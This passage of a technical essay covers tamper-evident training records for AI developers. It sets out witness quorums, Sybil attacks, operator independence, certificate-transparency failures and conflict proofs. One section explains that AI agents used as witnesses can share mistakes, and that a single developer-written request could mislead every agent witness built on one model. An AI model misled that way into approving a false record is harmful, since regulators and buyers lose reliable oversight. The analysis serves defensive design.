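A split can also block a record when nobody is cheating. Suppose the developer restores an old backup and mistakenly signs a different root at position 600. Four witnesses have already signed the original root, and the other three sign the new one. Neither root can ever reach five signatures, even though all seven witnesses are honest and online.

The Merkle Tree Certificates draft describes the same failure for certificate authorities, the companies that issue website certificates. If an authority signs two versions of its log, each witness may be locked to one version, and the authority may then be unable to add entries that browsers will accept. The draft has the authority open a new log with the next number, while everyone treats the failure as an incident. Browsers should accept only a limited range of log numbers, because otherwise an authority could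 hide an entry in a log numbered so far ahead that nobody is watching it.

A developer could do something similar by continuing Run 17 in a successor record. The opening entry should give both conflicting roots and explain what happened, and the company's master record should list the successor. Readers should refuse any successor that isn't listed there. They should also question the listed ones, since a developer could jam an embarrassing record on purpose to start a new one.

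### An experiment with robot swarms

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested quorums on an audit log shared by a group of robots. The log records each change in a robot's role, such as when a delivery robot with a low battery switches to patrol. Every robot has its own copy, and a record becomes final at a given position in the log when a quorum of robots has signed for it.

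They simulated fleets of 10, 50 and 100 robots, which can include up to 3, 16 and 33 dishonest robots, respectively. The quorums were 7, 34 and 67, which match Möller's formula. In 50 trials at each size, a dishonest robot signed two different records for one position. Every honest robot detected this in every trial, and no conflicting record became final.

The robots also ran as separate programs that communicated over network connections on a single computer. In one test the cheater was the program proposing the record, which is closer to a dishonest developer. It asked every honest program to sign two conflicting records for the same position. In runs with 9, 49 and 99 honest programs, all of them signed the first record and refused the second, so the second never got a quorum.

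These results mostly confirm that the code follows the rule, since the arithmetic already guarantees that a conflicting record can't become final. The detection result doesn't carry over to training records, because the robots send their signatures to each other and each sees both of the cheater's signatures, while witnesses see only what the developer sends them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the robots keep the list of what they have signed in temporary memory, so one that restarts and loses the list could help create a fork. A witness that loses its state poses the same danger.

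### What browsers require

Merkle Tree Certificates are the closest thing to a large-scale use of these ideas. A certificate authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and outside organizations called cosigners check the log and sign it. A certificate consists of the log entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures. The page of the IETF working group that writes the draft, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, lists version 08, dated November 1, 2026, as the latest. The details here come from version 05, from July, and later versions may differ.

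The draft leaves the threshold to each browser, which decides which combinations of cosigners to accept, and gives only general guidance. A browser should require the authority's own signature, to show that the authority issued the certificate, and a quorum of other cosigners, to show that the log is the same for everyone. Some applications may check the authority's signature alone. A larger quorum reduces how much the browser has to trust each cosigner but makes certificates bigger.

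Chrome uses a low threshold in its tests, requiring at least two signatures on any certificate that carries them. One must come from the authority and one from a recognized mirror, a cosigner that also keeps a full copy of the log. Chrome says the same requirement will apply in production. Slides from 2025 on transparency.dev show that Chrome had considered several options, including signatures from two outside mirrors and a signature from Chrome itself.

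A policy that accepts any one of several mirrors can't prevent a split, as the arithmetic above shows. A dishonest authority could show one version of its log to one mirror and another to a second, and different users would accept different versions. The draft relies on monitors to notice this. Monitors are people who read the public logs looking for certificates that shouldn't exist, and the draft says they should check the latest statement from every cosigner that any browser trusts. If a browser accepts any one of three cosigners, monitors should check all three. This takes little extra work, because honest cosigners of an honest log all have the same tree, so a monitor has to read the entries only once.

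A training record has no public monitors because its entries are confidential. A regulator that copied Chrome's rule would get the weak threshold without the monitors that compensate for it. The regulator would do better to publish one list of witnesses with a threshold from Möller's table and ask customers to use the same list.

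## Distinct and independent witnesses

The threshold arithmetic assumes that the seven witnesses on a regulator's list are separate parties that would become dishonest independently of one another. A list of seven public keys can't establish that. If the developer secretly holds three of the keys, a five-of-seven policy gives no protection.

People who call two witnesses "different" may mean any of four things:

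| Claim | What would support it | How it can be true and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| They have different keys | Comparing the keys | One person created both |
| They run on different machines | Inspecting the machines | One company operates both |
| They belong to different organizations | Company registers | One parent company owns both |
| They would not fail or collude together | Knowledge of their owners, funding, laws and software | They share a weakness nobody has noticed |

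A program can check that witnesses use different keys, but a person has to investigate whether the witnesses are independent. The IETF draft for Merkle Tree Certificates, for example, gives every cosigner an identifier and requires software to reject a certificate that lists the same identifier twice. A company that registers two identifiers would still pass this check and count as two cosigners.

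Hardware checks go a little further. Transparency.dev describes a prototype witness that runs in a protected cloud environment. Outsiders can audit its code and use published logs to confirm that nobody else can reach the signing key. Such a witness would be hard for its operator to tamper with, but one company could still rent two of them.

### The Sybil attack

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the trick of posing as many participants at once. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which spread work over many strangers' computers so that a few bad ones do little harm. A hash of a public key is a good identity in that nobody else can forge it and it stays the same from one message to the next. But it doesn't show how many other identities the same person has, and creating another key takes only a moment.

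Douceur asked whether participants could detect duplicate identities without a central authority. The only direct method is to set each claimed identity a task that one computer couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as finding a number whose hash ends in a long run of zeros. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can take them one after another on the same machine and create any number of identities. Such a test would be especially weak against an AI developer, because a witness needs only a small server and the developer has many of the fastest chips available.

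The participants could also vouch for each other. Douceur proved that if a system accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for, then *q* dishonest members can bring in as many false identities as they like. Suppose readers add any witness that two existing witnesses vouch for, and witnesses 6 and 7 are dishonest. A five-of-seven policy withstands two dishonest witnesses, but these two can vouch for three more that they control. The policy soon fails at any threshold that still lets the record continue.

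Douceur concluded that large open networks need some authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party. Some designers rely on such an authority without realizing it. One storage network identified computers by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organizations that assign them. A proposed privacy feature for a newer type of address would have removed much of that protection. Treating every web domain on a list of training witnesses as a separate organization would be the same mistake, because one organization can buy many domains.

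Distinct identities are easier to establish for training witnesses than for participants in an open network, because a regulator needs to know only a handful of organizations. The regulator can be the authority on identity, but it needs a rule for deciding which witnesses count as separate.

### Two rules for deciding who is separate

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes signed records of individual decisions by AI systems in use, such as a decision to block an output. A witness can sign for the latest record in a chain. Its signature counts only if all of these hold:

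- The reader accepts the witness and the producer as distinct identities.
- They have different public keys.
- The reader's policy explicitly accepts the witness as independent of the producer.

Abak notes that different keys are not enough to show that witnesses are independent, because one actor can control several keys. A producer also can't make its key acceptable by writing it into its own record. If the reader hasn't supplied the information needed for a check, the software withholds the result rather than treating the check as passed. A regulator could reasonably apply the same rule to training records by treating a witness's signature as missing until somebody has checked who owns the witness.

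AIREP is experimental, and its rule covers only the relationship between a witness and the producer. In a quorum, the witnesses also have to be independent of each other. Seven witnesses therefore require seven checks against the developer and 21 between pairs of witnesses.

Web browsers have a rule that has been used much more in practice. Before Chrome accepts a website's certificate, it looks for signed receipts from public certificate logs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two receipts must come from distinct operators "as recognized by Chrome", meaning operators with separate entries in a list that Google publishes. A certificate with three receipts can therefore have two from the same company.

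Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a company that applies to be listed as a separate operator asserts that it is organizationally independent of all existing operators, and it must tell Google if this changes. Google tests the company's logs for as long as they run, including whether they show the same entries from every point of view, but it initially relies on the company's own statement that it is independent.

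According to Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025), Firefox uses the same list. This spares Mozilla from vetting operators, but if Google wrongly lists two related companies as separate, both browsers will treat them as separate. The pool of operators is also small. Treitz found that the major browsers trust seven or eight log operators.

Google's list also records when a log changes operators, so a receipt is credited to whoever operated the log when the receipt was issued. A list of training witnesses would need a similar history. If the owner of witness 4 buys witness 3 in 2028, the two witnesses' signatures from 2026 should still count as two, but those made after the sale should count as one. Witness 3 should also destroy its old key before the sale, as a retiring witness would.

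### One operator with three keys

The 0.4% chance of a split given earlier for a five-of-seven policy applies when seven separate operators each hold one key and have an illustrative 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance can be much higher if one operator holds several keys and misuses them all when dishonest.

Suppose one operator holds three of the seven keys and four others hold one each. The large operator is dishonest 5% of the time, and its three keys are then enough for two conflicting histories to be certified. If it is honest, at least three of the other four operators would have to be dishonest, which adds less than 0.05 percentage points. The total is about 5%, 13 times as high as with seven independent operators, even though the list of keys looks the same.

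| Who holds the seven keys | Chance of three or more bad keys |
|---|---|
| Seven operators with one each | 0.4% |
| One operator with two, five with one each | 1.2% |
| Two operators with two each, three with one each | 1.6% |
| One operator with three, four with one each | 5.0% |

The operator with three keys can also stop the record on its own, because only four witnesses can sign when it is offline. Raising the threshold to six would cut the chance of a split to about 0.07%, but the record would then stop whenever any two keys were unavailable.

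Readers can avoid the problem by counting operators instead of keys. The last arrangement has five operators. If the policy requires four of them, a split again takes three dishonest operators, which has a probability of about 0.1%. That is lower than with seven separate operators under five-of-seven, but the record can tolerate only one silent operator instead of two.

Some public logs use a policy language that can count each operator once, even if it runs several machines. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a policy that requires signatures from three out of ten operators and accepts a signature from any one of each operator's machines. An operator can then use a backup machine to stay available without gaining a second vote.

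An operator's machines must share one record of what they have signed, however. If two machines keep separate records, the developer can submit the regulator's version of the history to one and the buyer's version to the other. Both machines behave correctly, yet the operator has signed both histories. Google's TrustFabric team, which builds software for public logs, seems to avoid this in its staging witness. The website transparency.dev describes that witness as having entry points in several regions, all backed by one database.

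Valsorda also warns that with a threshold as low as three of ten, monitors need signatures from at least eight operators, because any eight and any three of the ten must have at least one in common. Training records have no public monitors, but a regulator could fill that role by requiring eight signatures while customers require only three. The two sets of signatures would be sure to share only one operator, who would have to be honest. If the regulator required all ten, the sets would share three operators, and the arrangement would withstand two dishonest ones.

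### Causes that reach several witnesses at once

Separate organizations can still fail together. Hardenize, a web security company, pointed out in a post that most certificate logs ran the same software, so one serious flaw could let an attacker into several of them. It also noted that the operators might all be in one country, where somebody could legally compel them to do the wrong thing.

Even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the risk. If the seven separate operators in the earlier example also face a 1% chance of a software flaw that gives an attacker all seven keys, the chance of three or more bad keys rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Adding more witnesses that run the same program cannot bring that chance below 1%.

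A five-of-seven policy withstands two dishonest witnesses or two silent ones, so a reasonable rule is that no single owner, government, cloud provider, piece of software or other cause should be able to compromise or silence more than two. The rule is demanding, since seven witnesses then need at least four different programs, written by different people. Even so, pairs of related witnesses raise the risk to three or four times that of seven unrelated witnesses, as the table shows.

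### When the witnesses are AI agents

Some witness operators will probably hand part of the work to AI agents. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) explains how agents can all follow the rules and still approve something wrong. In its example, several agents review a proposal to let a software account change a live system that it can currently only read. They examine the same request and evidence, and each one proves its identity, answers on time and votes only once. A quorum approves the change, which breaks an important security boundary.

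He and Yu call such an error an epistemic fault. Quorum theory usually limits how many members may misbehave and assumes that the rest judge correctly. He and Yu add a limit on how many rule-following members may endorse the same wrong answer. If five of seven members must approve a request and two are dishonest, three mistaken members are enough for an invalid request to pass. Agents are likely to make the same mistake if they share a model, training data, prompts, search sources or tools.

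They argue that adding agents helps only if it measurably reduces the chance of many agents making the same mistake. Giving the agents different names, or even different suppliers, doesn't guarantee this. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program sometimes failed together.

An ordinary witness makes no such judgments. It combines a few hashes and compares the result with the hash it stored, so every correct program gets the same answer. Seven agents built on one model could therefore all run this check safely, as long as a conventional program does the arithmetic and controls the signing key.

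Agents are risky as witnesses when they have to make decisions around the check, such as whether Run 18 is really a new run, whether to start again after losing their stored state, or whether a re-run training segment is close enough to the original. The developer writes much of what an agent reads when it makes these decisions, so one carefully worded request could mislead every witness that uses the same model. Worse, the witnesses might use a model made by the developer whose record they are checking. A person should make these decisions. If an auditor does use agents to judge entries, signatures from its second key shouldn't count toward the witness quorum.

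### How many witnesses exist now

The public witness networks are small. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the first ready-made trust policy that the Sigsum project released for production use. Its three witnesses are run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, separate companies with the same parent. Rudberg calls this shared ownership a weakness that later policies will probably reduce by adding other operators. Mullvad also pays for Glasklar's work on the project, according to Sigsum's website.

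Google's 15 ArmoredWitness devices are spread more widely and held by custodians, but transparency.dev considers TrustFabric the only "reputational unit" behind them, meaning the only organization whose reputation is at stake. A January 2025 thread on the Sigsum mailing list discussed a three-of-five policy that the developer Simon Josefsson had written for a software release, with Google behind every witness. Someone suggested a group name that would make Google's role clearer, and Josefsson objected that it was avoidable advertising. Dahlberg replied that users ought to know, because Google chooses the custodians and controls the devices' software updates. The policy is useful only to people who have some trust in Google.

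The Witness Network project maintains the shared lists of logs that public witnesses load. Valsorda, who was building a public directory of encryption keys, joined by submitting three lines with the log's key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day and a contact address. A handful of witnesses then added the log. Valsorda chose three operators, TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys, and required signatures from two of them.

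Geomys, Valsorda's organization, also runs the directory. In principle it could sign two versions, send one to TrustFabric and the other to Mullvad, and get two signatures on each. This hardly matters because the directory is a demonstration that uses test witnesses. A developer that put its own witness on the list for its training record would have the same power, but AIREP's rule would exclude that witness.

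The operators named here have only three owners: Google, Geomys, and the parent of the three Sigsum companies. As Möller's table showed, a policy needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one outage. Some of these witnesses also aren't meant for serious use. TrustFabric lists one witness for development and one for staging, and is still preparing its production witness. The Geomys staging witness runs on the same machine as the company's production certificate logs, and its uptime alerts don't go to anyone's phone.

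Chrome vets its cosigners much more strictly. Its test program for Merkle Tree Certificates is open only to organizations that already run a certificate authority or a certificate log in Chrome. Chrome says it will check their servers continuously and expects them to be up at least 99% of the time, which allows about seven hours of downtime a month. It will also check that each mirror's copy stays within a few minutes of the original and only grows. Operators that pass still need new keys for production.

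Chrome also had to find enough operators. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, writes that there are "few incentives to operate a CT log", and that finding enough capacity has been a challenge for years. At least at first, Chrome therefore requires each certificate authority to run a mirror that all the others can use, and an authority's own mirror doesn't count for its own certificates.

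### Who could witness training records

The assessment here is an inference from how these other networks work.

| Candidate | Reason to do it well | Who would pay | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | They rely on the record themselves | Taxpayers | A government could pressure its own agency |
| Government AI safety institutes | They need reliable facts about models | Taxpayers | They may depend on developers for access, and share a government with the regulator |
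| Rival developers | They want to catch a cheating competitor | Themselves, as a condition of being witnessed | They learn the pace of a competitor's run, or trade favors |
| Universities | Research interest and reputation | Grants | Staff leave, and AI companies fund some of the grants |
| Standards bodies | Neutrality is their business | Membership fees | Developers may be members |
| Existing witness operators | They already have the software and experience | Mostly themselves | Few owners, and best-effort service |

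Regulators are the strongest candidates, because a regulator acting as a witness can protect other readers directly. If the buyer's policy requires the regulator's signature by name, in addition to the usual five, the developer can't get the buyer to accept a version that conflicts with the one the regulator signed. This holds even if every other witness is dishonest, provided that the regulator's witness follows the rules and keeps its stored state. However, the buyer can't accept new versions while the regulator's witness is offline, and a buyer in another country may not want to depend on a foreign government.

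Rival developers can serve as witnesses. Chrome's mirrors are a close precedent, since certificate authorities also compete with each other. A competitor has a motive to report a conflict, but also a motive to delay signing. A five-of-seven policy can tolerate delays from up to two witnesses. The greater risk is that two developers agree to sign whatever the other needs. The limit of two witnesses per shared cause should therefore treat all AI developers as one group, even though they are separate companies.

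Google is hard to place on the list because it trains large models and also runs a good share of the existing witnesses. The signature of Google's TrustFabric team should not count toward the quorum for Google's own training records, and for anyone else's it belongs in the group of rival developers.

Running a witness costs little, since it stores only one position and one root hash per record. Valsorda observes that operators can therefore run witnesses for free as a public service. The main expenses are protecting the key and having someone available when things break. A training record can wait a day for a signature, so a university wouldn't need staff on call all night. If witnesses are paid, the developer shouldn't choose which ones to pay, because it could drop any that refuse to sign. A fixed fee that the regulator collects and distributes would avoid this.

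Witnesses learn less about a training run than developers might fear. A witness never receives the entries, and making entries daily under a random run name hides much of the rest. A rival acting as a witness would still learn that a run exists and when it started, which some companies would pay to know. Developers could have witnesses agree to confidentiality, though a competitor's promise is less reliable than that of a public body with a legal duty of secrecy.

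A workable list of seven witnesses might have regulators from two countries, universities in two others, one rival developer, one standards body and one existing witness operator that doesn't train models. No owner or government would control more than two of them. Someone would still need to check that they run different software, since all seven could easily install the same free program.

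## How conflicting histories are found and what they prove

A good list of seven witnesses can stop a developer from getting both versions of Run 17 certified, but not from signing both. The buyer may use a different list, or a salesperson may persuade it to accept the developer's signature alone. The regulator then holds a statement with root 55 and the buyer holds one with root 3, and somebody has to compare the two to find the conflict.

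### How the two statements can meet

The simplest way to find conflicting histories is for readers to compare what they hold, which engineers call gossip. Fasllija distinguishes between gossip inside a system's ordinary messages and gossip over a separate channel. Apple's Messages app does the first by adding hashes of Apple's key log to the encrypted part of a small share of messages, and the recipient's device compares them with its own. This takes no effort from users, but it works only between people who already write to each other. A regulator and a corporate customer usually don't, so they need a separate channel.

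With 40 readers, it's enough for each of the 39 customers to send its latest statement to the regulator. Comparing all 780 pairs of readers would be wasteful, because if the developer lied only to the regulator, 741 of those pairs are customers who hold the same root. The regulator's duty of confidentiality limits what it can tell customers, but it shouldn't stop customers from sending it a few lines of text.

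Monitors can also collect statements. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes two checks. Its author, Andrew Ayer, runs a certificate monitor. A monitor can calculate the root from the entries and compare it with the signed one, or look for two statements with the same size but different roots. The first check requires the entries, which an AI developer keeps private, but the second requires only the statements, so an auditor or a journalist could do it for training records.

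A witness that refuses the buyer's version already holds the developer's signature on that version. To prove the conflict, it also needs the developer's signature on the version it accepted earlier, but the C2SP protocol requires it to store only a position and a root hash. Witness operators should therefore keep the full signed text of everything they accept and compare it with what other witnesses have accepted. If four witnesses have signed for root 55 and three for root 3, neither version has a certificate, but any two witnesses that signed different roots can together prove the conflict.

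### The case for one public ledger

Seven witnesses, a threshold, a common list and checks on who owns whom make a complicated system for protecting one hash a day. The developer could instead post every statement to a single public ledger, such as a large blockchain, where all readers would look it up. The regulator and the buyer wouldn't have to agree on witnesses or even know about each other. A court in 2032 could consult the ledger after some of the witnesses had closed. Blockchain validators, who sign its blocks, also have a deposit at stake, unlike witnesses.

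Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues agree in *Consistency-or-Die* (2024) that a blockchain gives all its readers the same view, but they reject it for messaging apps because ordinary users can't realistically run the software that checks a whole chain. This is less of a problem for AI training histories, because a regulator or a large company can run that software.

For a handful of institutional readers, then, a ledger is a serious alternative to witnesses. But it helps only if each reader looks up everything posted under the run's name and treats a second root for the same position as a conflict. If the developer posts both roots, a regulator who checks only for 55 and a buyer who checks only for 3 will both be satisfied. The naming rules are still necessary, because the developer can post the buyer's version as Run 18.

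An ordinary ledger also records whatever hash the developer posts, without checking a consistency proof. If the developer rewrites entry three and posts the new root, everyone will see the same root, but each reader has to ask for a proof that it extends the old one. Witnesses check that proof before they sign.

Everyone must see the same ledger, which again depends on quorums. A reader who relies on the validators' signatures assumes that most validators are honest. Avarikioti and colleagues point out that the threat of losing a deposit deters a validator only if cheating would earn it less than the deposit. Their remedy, in which readers forward certificates to independent servers, works even if nobody knows which server is honest. A reader who sees two conflicting ledgers accepts neither and stops permanently, so an attacker who can afford to create a conflict can lock readers out but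 can't trick them into accepting either ledger.

Some services use something much weaker than a blockchain. According to Brorsson and colleagues, WhatsApp puts its data in an online storage bucket that keeps it for five years, so its users depend on one outside company.

For training records, it is probably best to combine witnesses with a ledger by having the developer post each day's quorum certificate to the ledger. The witnesses check that the developer has only added to the record, while the ledger establishes the date and gives later readers a place to find the certificate.

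### The conflict proof

A conflict proof is a small file that anyone can check without the developer's help. The checker confirms that the file's two statements name the same record and that both signatures verify with the developer's key. If the positions match and the roots differ, as with roots 55 and 3 at position six, the two statements are enough to prove the conflict.

When the positions differ, the file also needs hashes that rebuild the later signed root but not the earlier one. In the buyer's eight-entry version, the hashes 39, 16 and 19 combine to give 56, the root signed at position eight. The hashes 39 and 16 combine to give 3 at position six, but the developer signed 55 there.

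A witness may receive these hashes from the developer, in the consistency proof sent with a signature request. A developer careful to hide its cheating would send wrong hashes. The witness would still refuse to sign, but it would need the correct hashes from the buyer to prove the conflict.

Kucherenko and colleagues prove that, in Fortress, dishonest users can't frame an honest server without forging its signature. An honest server computes only one hash per time period, so a second hash with a valid signature would have to be forged. A developer that signs only one root for each position has the same protection.

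### Whom the proof convicts

The proof shows that whoever controlled the developer's key signed two incompatible histories. It doesn't show which one is true, and both may be false. To connect the key to a company, the regulator needs a register of developers' keys made before any dispute. Otherwise the developer could deny owning the key.

If both statements carry quorum certificates, the proof also shows which witnesses broke the rules by signing both. For example, if witnesses 1 to 5 signed the regulator's version and witnesses 3 to 7 signed the buyer's, then witnesses 3, 4 and 5 signed both. Any two conflicting certificates under a *k*-of-*n* policy expose at least 2*k* − *n* such witnesses, which is three for five-of-seven. Avarikioti and colleagues describe how blockchains use the same evidence to decide whose deposit to take.

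Witnesses 1, 2, 6 and 7 signed only one version each, so there is no evidence against them. If the regulator and the buyer used very different lists, there may be no witness that signed both versions, and the proof is then evidence against only the developer. The proof also doesn't show whether a witness that signed both was bribed or lost its stored state, so its operator has to explain what happened, as the developer does.

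### Certificate logs that signed two histories

Logs of website certificates have signed conflicting checkpoint statements, which their operators call signed tree heads (STHs). Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025), counted 23 log failures since 2016, of which 16 were fatal, meaning the log could not continue. Four of the 23 involved conflicting tree heads, and all four were fatal.

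| Log | Cause | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izenpe, 2016 | A test log used the production log's key | Mailing-list discussion and Chrome's monitoring | Chrome stopped counting all its receipts, including old ones |
| Venafi, 2017 | A recovery system restored an old backup | Ayer's report | Chrome stopped counting receipts issued after the last good statement |
| Trust Asia, 2020 (two logs) | The operator connected a test log to the production database | Report on Chrome's mailing list | Fatal for both logs |

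Izenpe had set up the test log for customers who couldn't connect to the real one, according to *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016), a thread on Chrome's mailing list. Both logs signed with the same key, so anyone who collected statements from both saw a single log with two histories. In *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, Sleevi (2016) announced for Chrome that the cause didn't matter, because a consistent view is a critical security requirement.

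After the first report in the Trust Asia case, another participant searched a private collection of signed statements and posted what it contained. The exchange, in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020), shows the value of keeping old statements, even when they seem worthless.

transparency.dev's summary of Ayer's talk notes that log checks are meant to catch malicious operators but in practice have caught innocent mistakes. That should make a regulator slow to assume fraud when an AI developer's statements conflict. However, the count includes only conflicts that monitors could see. An operator who deliberately showed all the monitors one version and a few victims another wouldn't be in it.

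Faulty hardware can also cause a mismatch. In 2021, Ayer's monitor found that the signed root of a log called Yeti 2022 didn't match its entries at size 65,569,149. According to agwa.name, Ayer traced the problem to one entry, calculated its hash, and flipped the bits of that hash one at a time. One of the altered hashes fitted the signed tree, so a single flipped bit, perhaps from a cosmic ray, had ruined the log. This wasn't equivocation, because the log had only one history. An AI developer with a similar mismatch could repeat the test to show that it was accidental.

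Most of the mistakes behind these conflicts are preventable. Ayer recommends log software that detects a reused key and stops two programs from writing to the same log. An AI developer that tests its logging system should use a separate key and record name for the tests.

### Stolen keys and restored backups

A developer whose key signed two conflicting histories will probably say that someone stole the key or that an engineer restored an old backup. Either may be true, so the regulator needs ways to check.

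A thief can sign anything with the stolen key, but can't easily imitate the developer's dealings with the buyer. If the buyer received root 3 from the developer's sales office, along with the contract and the model, the developer has to explain how a thief got it there. The thief would also have needed the private record, since the buyer's version has five of the same six entries. If honest witnesses signed the statement in March, a key stolen in June can't have been used to make it.

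After being caught, the developer could also publish its own key and claim that someone else made the second signature. Cosignatures from before the leak would show that the signature already existed. A sensible rule would hold the developer responsible for everything its key signs until it reports a theft, much as a bank may hold customers responsible until they report a lost card.

Accepting the excuse of a stolen key also casts doubt on signatures that the developer wants to keep. When a certificate log's private key was compromised in 2020, browsers retired the log but still counted its old receipts toward a requirement meant to ensure that certificates had backup receipts, according to agwa.name. A training record's old signatures have no such secondary use, so a regulator should accept only those that witnesses dated before the theft.

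Venafi's log is the model case of a conflicting history explained by a restored backup. On February 28, 2017, an outage of Amazon's storage service stopped the log's backups, leaving the last good one from 17:36 GMT. At 18:42 the log signed a correct statement covering 90,167 entries. Its server later shut down, and the recovery system loaded the 17:36 backup. At 22:22 the log signed a statement covering only 90,161 entries, with a different history, and showed it to nine monitors over about two minutes. The operator noticed, restored the right data, and signed for 90,167 entries again at 22:32.

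Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that Venafi's log couldn't link the two tree sizes with a valid consistency proof, and that the certificate at position 90,160 wasn't the one Ayer had recorded there. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the certificate log specification, argued against removing the log if Venafi could show that every certificate in the wrong tree was also in the right one. Laurie thought this would meet the system's intent, if not its letter.

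Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome project disagreed, arguing that a log might have promised to include a certificate during the confusion and then failed to do so, which comparing the two trees wouldn't reveal. Venafi replied that it had issued no promises between the two statements. Ayer objected that monitoring software raises an alarm whenever it encounters the bad statement, which will circulate forever. Excusing it would require a new system for cancelling signed statements, which Ayer didn't think was worth the extra complexity. Chrome removed the log, and Sleevi's *Disqualify the Venafi CT Log* set the cutoff at 18:42:26 UTC, the time of the last good statement.

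Ayer and Sleevi were right about certificate logs, because browsers can easily drop one and use another. A training run has only one record, so throwing it away would punish the readers too. A better response is to keep both statements as evidence, continue in a successor record, and let the penalty depend on whether the backup story holds up:

| Question | Restored backup | Deliberate split |
|---|---|---|
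| Where do the versions diverge? | Just after the backup | At the entry the developer wants to hide |
| What differs? | Recent events, lost or entered again in another order | Facts about the training |
| Who received each version? | Whoever asked at the time | Particular readers |
| How long do both versions grow? | Until someone notices | As long as both readers keep asking |

Run 17 fails on every line. The two versions of its training history differ on the second dataset, the regulator always receives one and the buyer the other, and the developer keeps extending both.

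### What a formal analysis of certificate logs found

Detecting a conflict doesn't always identify who is responsible. In September 2026, Treitz analyzed this problem for website certificates with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist.

In the threat model, the attacker controls the network and any corrupt parties but can't break signatures or hash functions. Certificate authorities issue certificates, logs issue signed receipts for them, and monitors read the logs. All three can be corrupt. A corrupt log can show different versions of its contents but can't fake a Merkle proof. A browser accepts a certificate only with receipts from two different logs. Website owners tell the monitor which certificates are genuine.

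The goal is accountability. If a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence has to identify everyone responsible and nobody innocent. The model compares three designs, and this is what each achieves when the monitor is honest:

| Design | What browsers send the monitor | Can it identify the guilty authority if logs are corrupt? | Can it convict a corrupt log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | Nothing | No | No |
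| Receipt auditing | Certificates and their receipts | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip | Signed statements about the log | No | Yes |

Plain logging fails because a corrupt authority can issue a false certificate while corrupt logs sign receipts for it and hide the entry from the monitor. Laurie and colleagues conceded in a 2021 draft that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party for this reason.

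Receipt auditing works because the browser gives the monitor the false certificate itself, which carries the authority's signature. Each receipt is a log's promise to include the certificate, so the monitor can also catch a log that failed to include it. Chrome does this for a random sample of certificates from users who opt in. If a browser audits each certificate with probability *p* and an attacker shows false certificates to *n* such browsers, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance is about 63%.

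The drawback is that users reveal which sites they visit to a monitor run by Google. That monitor could also ignore what it receives. Treitz shows that signed receipts from the monitor would let a website's owner expose this, but only sketches the idea.

With gossip, browsers send only the log's signed root hashes. When the monitor asks the log to prove that its current version extends one of those roots, a log that equivocated can't do so, and the monitor correctly blames the log. But the monitor never sees the hidden certificate, so it can't tell whether an authority also did wrong by issuing a false certificate or the log is hiding a valid one.

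This matters less for training records, because the developer both writes the entries and keeps the log. Two conflicting roots already point to the developer, but they don't show what it lied about. To reveal the disputed books, the buyer has to give the regulator its third entry with an inclusion proof. Like Chrome's users, the buyer gives up some privacy by doing this, and its contract may forbid the disclosure. A regulator could require developers to let customers share entries with it.

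The model also assumes a private connection between the monitor and each log. Without one, an attacker could replay a reply that an honest log sent before adding a certificate, making the log appear dishonest. Two different signed roots for the same position prove a conflict however they arrived, so they don't require this assumption. The model includes no witnesses or quorum certificates, so its results don't show how much those would add.

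### A hidden committee of users

Some researchers have tried to prevent or detect split views without a fixed list of witnesses. Brorsson and colleagues designed a protocol for messaging apps, where a company runs a directory of its users' encryption keys and could show false keys to a few people. They call it GOD-less broadcast because it gives up guaranteed output delivery. The company can withhold data, but two honest users who accept a version for the same period should almost certainly have the same one. Each period has four phases:

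1. The company collects the new data.
2. It signs the result and sends it to every user.
3. Each user's software runs a private lottery based on a fresh random value. The winners sign the version they received and attach proof that they won.
4. Every user downloads the winners' signatures and checks that enough of them match the version it received. If not, it leaves the system for good.

Nobody can tell who won a place on the committee until the winners send their signatures, so the company can't bribe them in advance. By then, it has already chosen which history to show to whom. To stop the company from corrupting winners afterwards, the winners' software can also switch to a new signing key and erase the old one before it sends anything. Brorsson and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of active users are corrupt, and estimate that an iPhone 12 needs about two seconds to check 1,000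 winners.

The lottery needs to draw many winners. Suppose a quarter of the users are dishonest. If the company splits the honest users evenly between two versions and the dishonest ones sign both, each version gets signatures from about 62.5% of the winners. If the company is honest and the dishonest users stay silent, the only version gets about 75%. With 10,000 winners, that is 6,250 signatures against 7,500, and chance typically changes either number by less than 100, so a quorum of 7,000 separates the two cases. With ten winners, the averages are 6.25 and 7.5, and chance changes them by two or three, so no quorum reliably separates them.

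A training record might have a few dozen readers, so it would be better for all of them to sign, making them an ordinary fixed group of witnesses. The developer could still invent customers to outvote the real ones. Kucherenko and colleagues criticize GOD-less broadcast on this point, because it relies on an outside authority to confirm users' identities, which brings back the trusted third party the scheme was meant to remove. For training records, the regulator could keep the register of customers, but it would then be that third party.

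A user who leaves the system because too few signatures arrived also can't prove to anyone that the company cheated, since the company may simply have withheld the signatures.

### Fortress and networks of contacts

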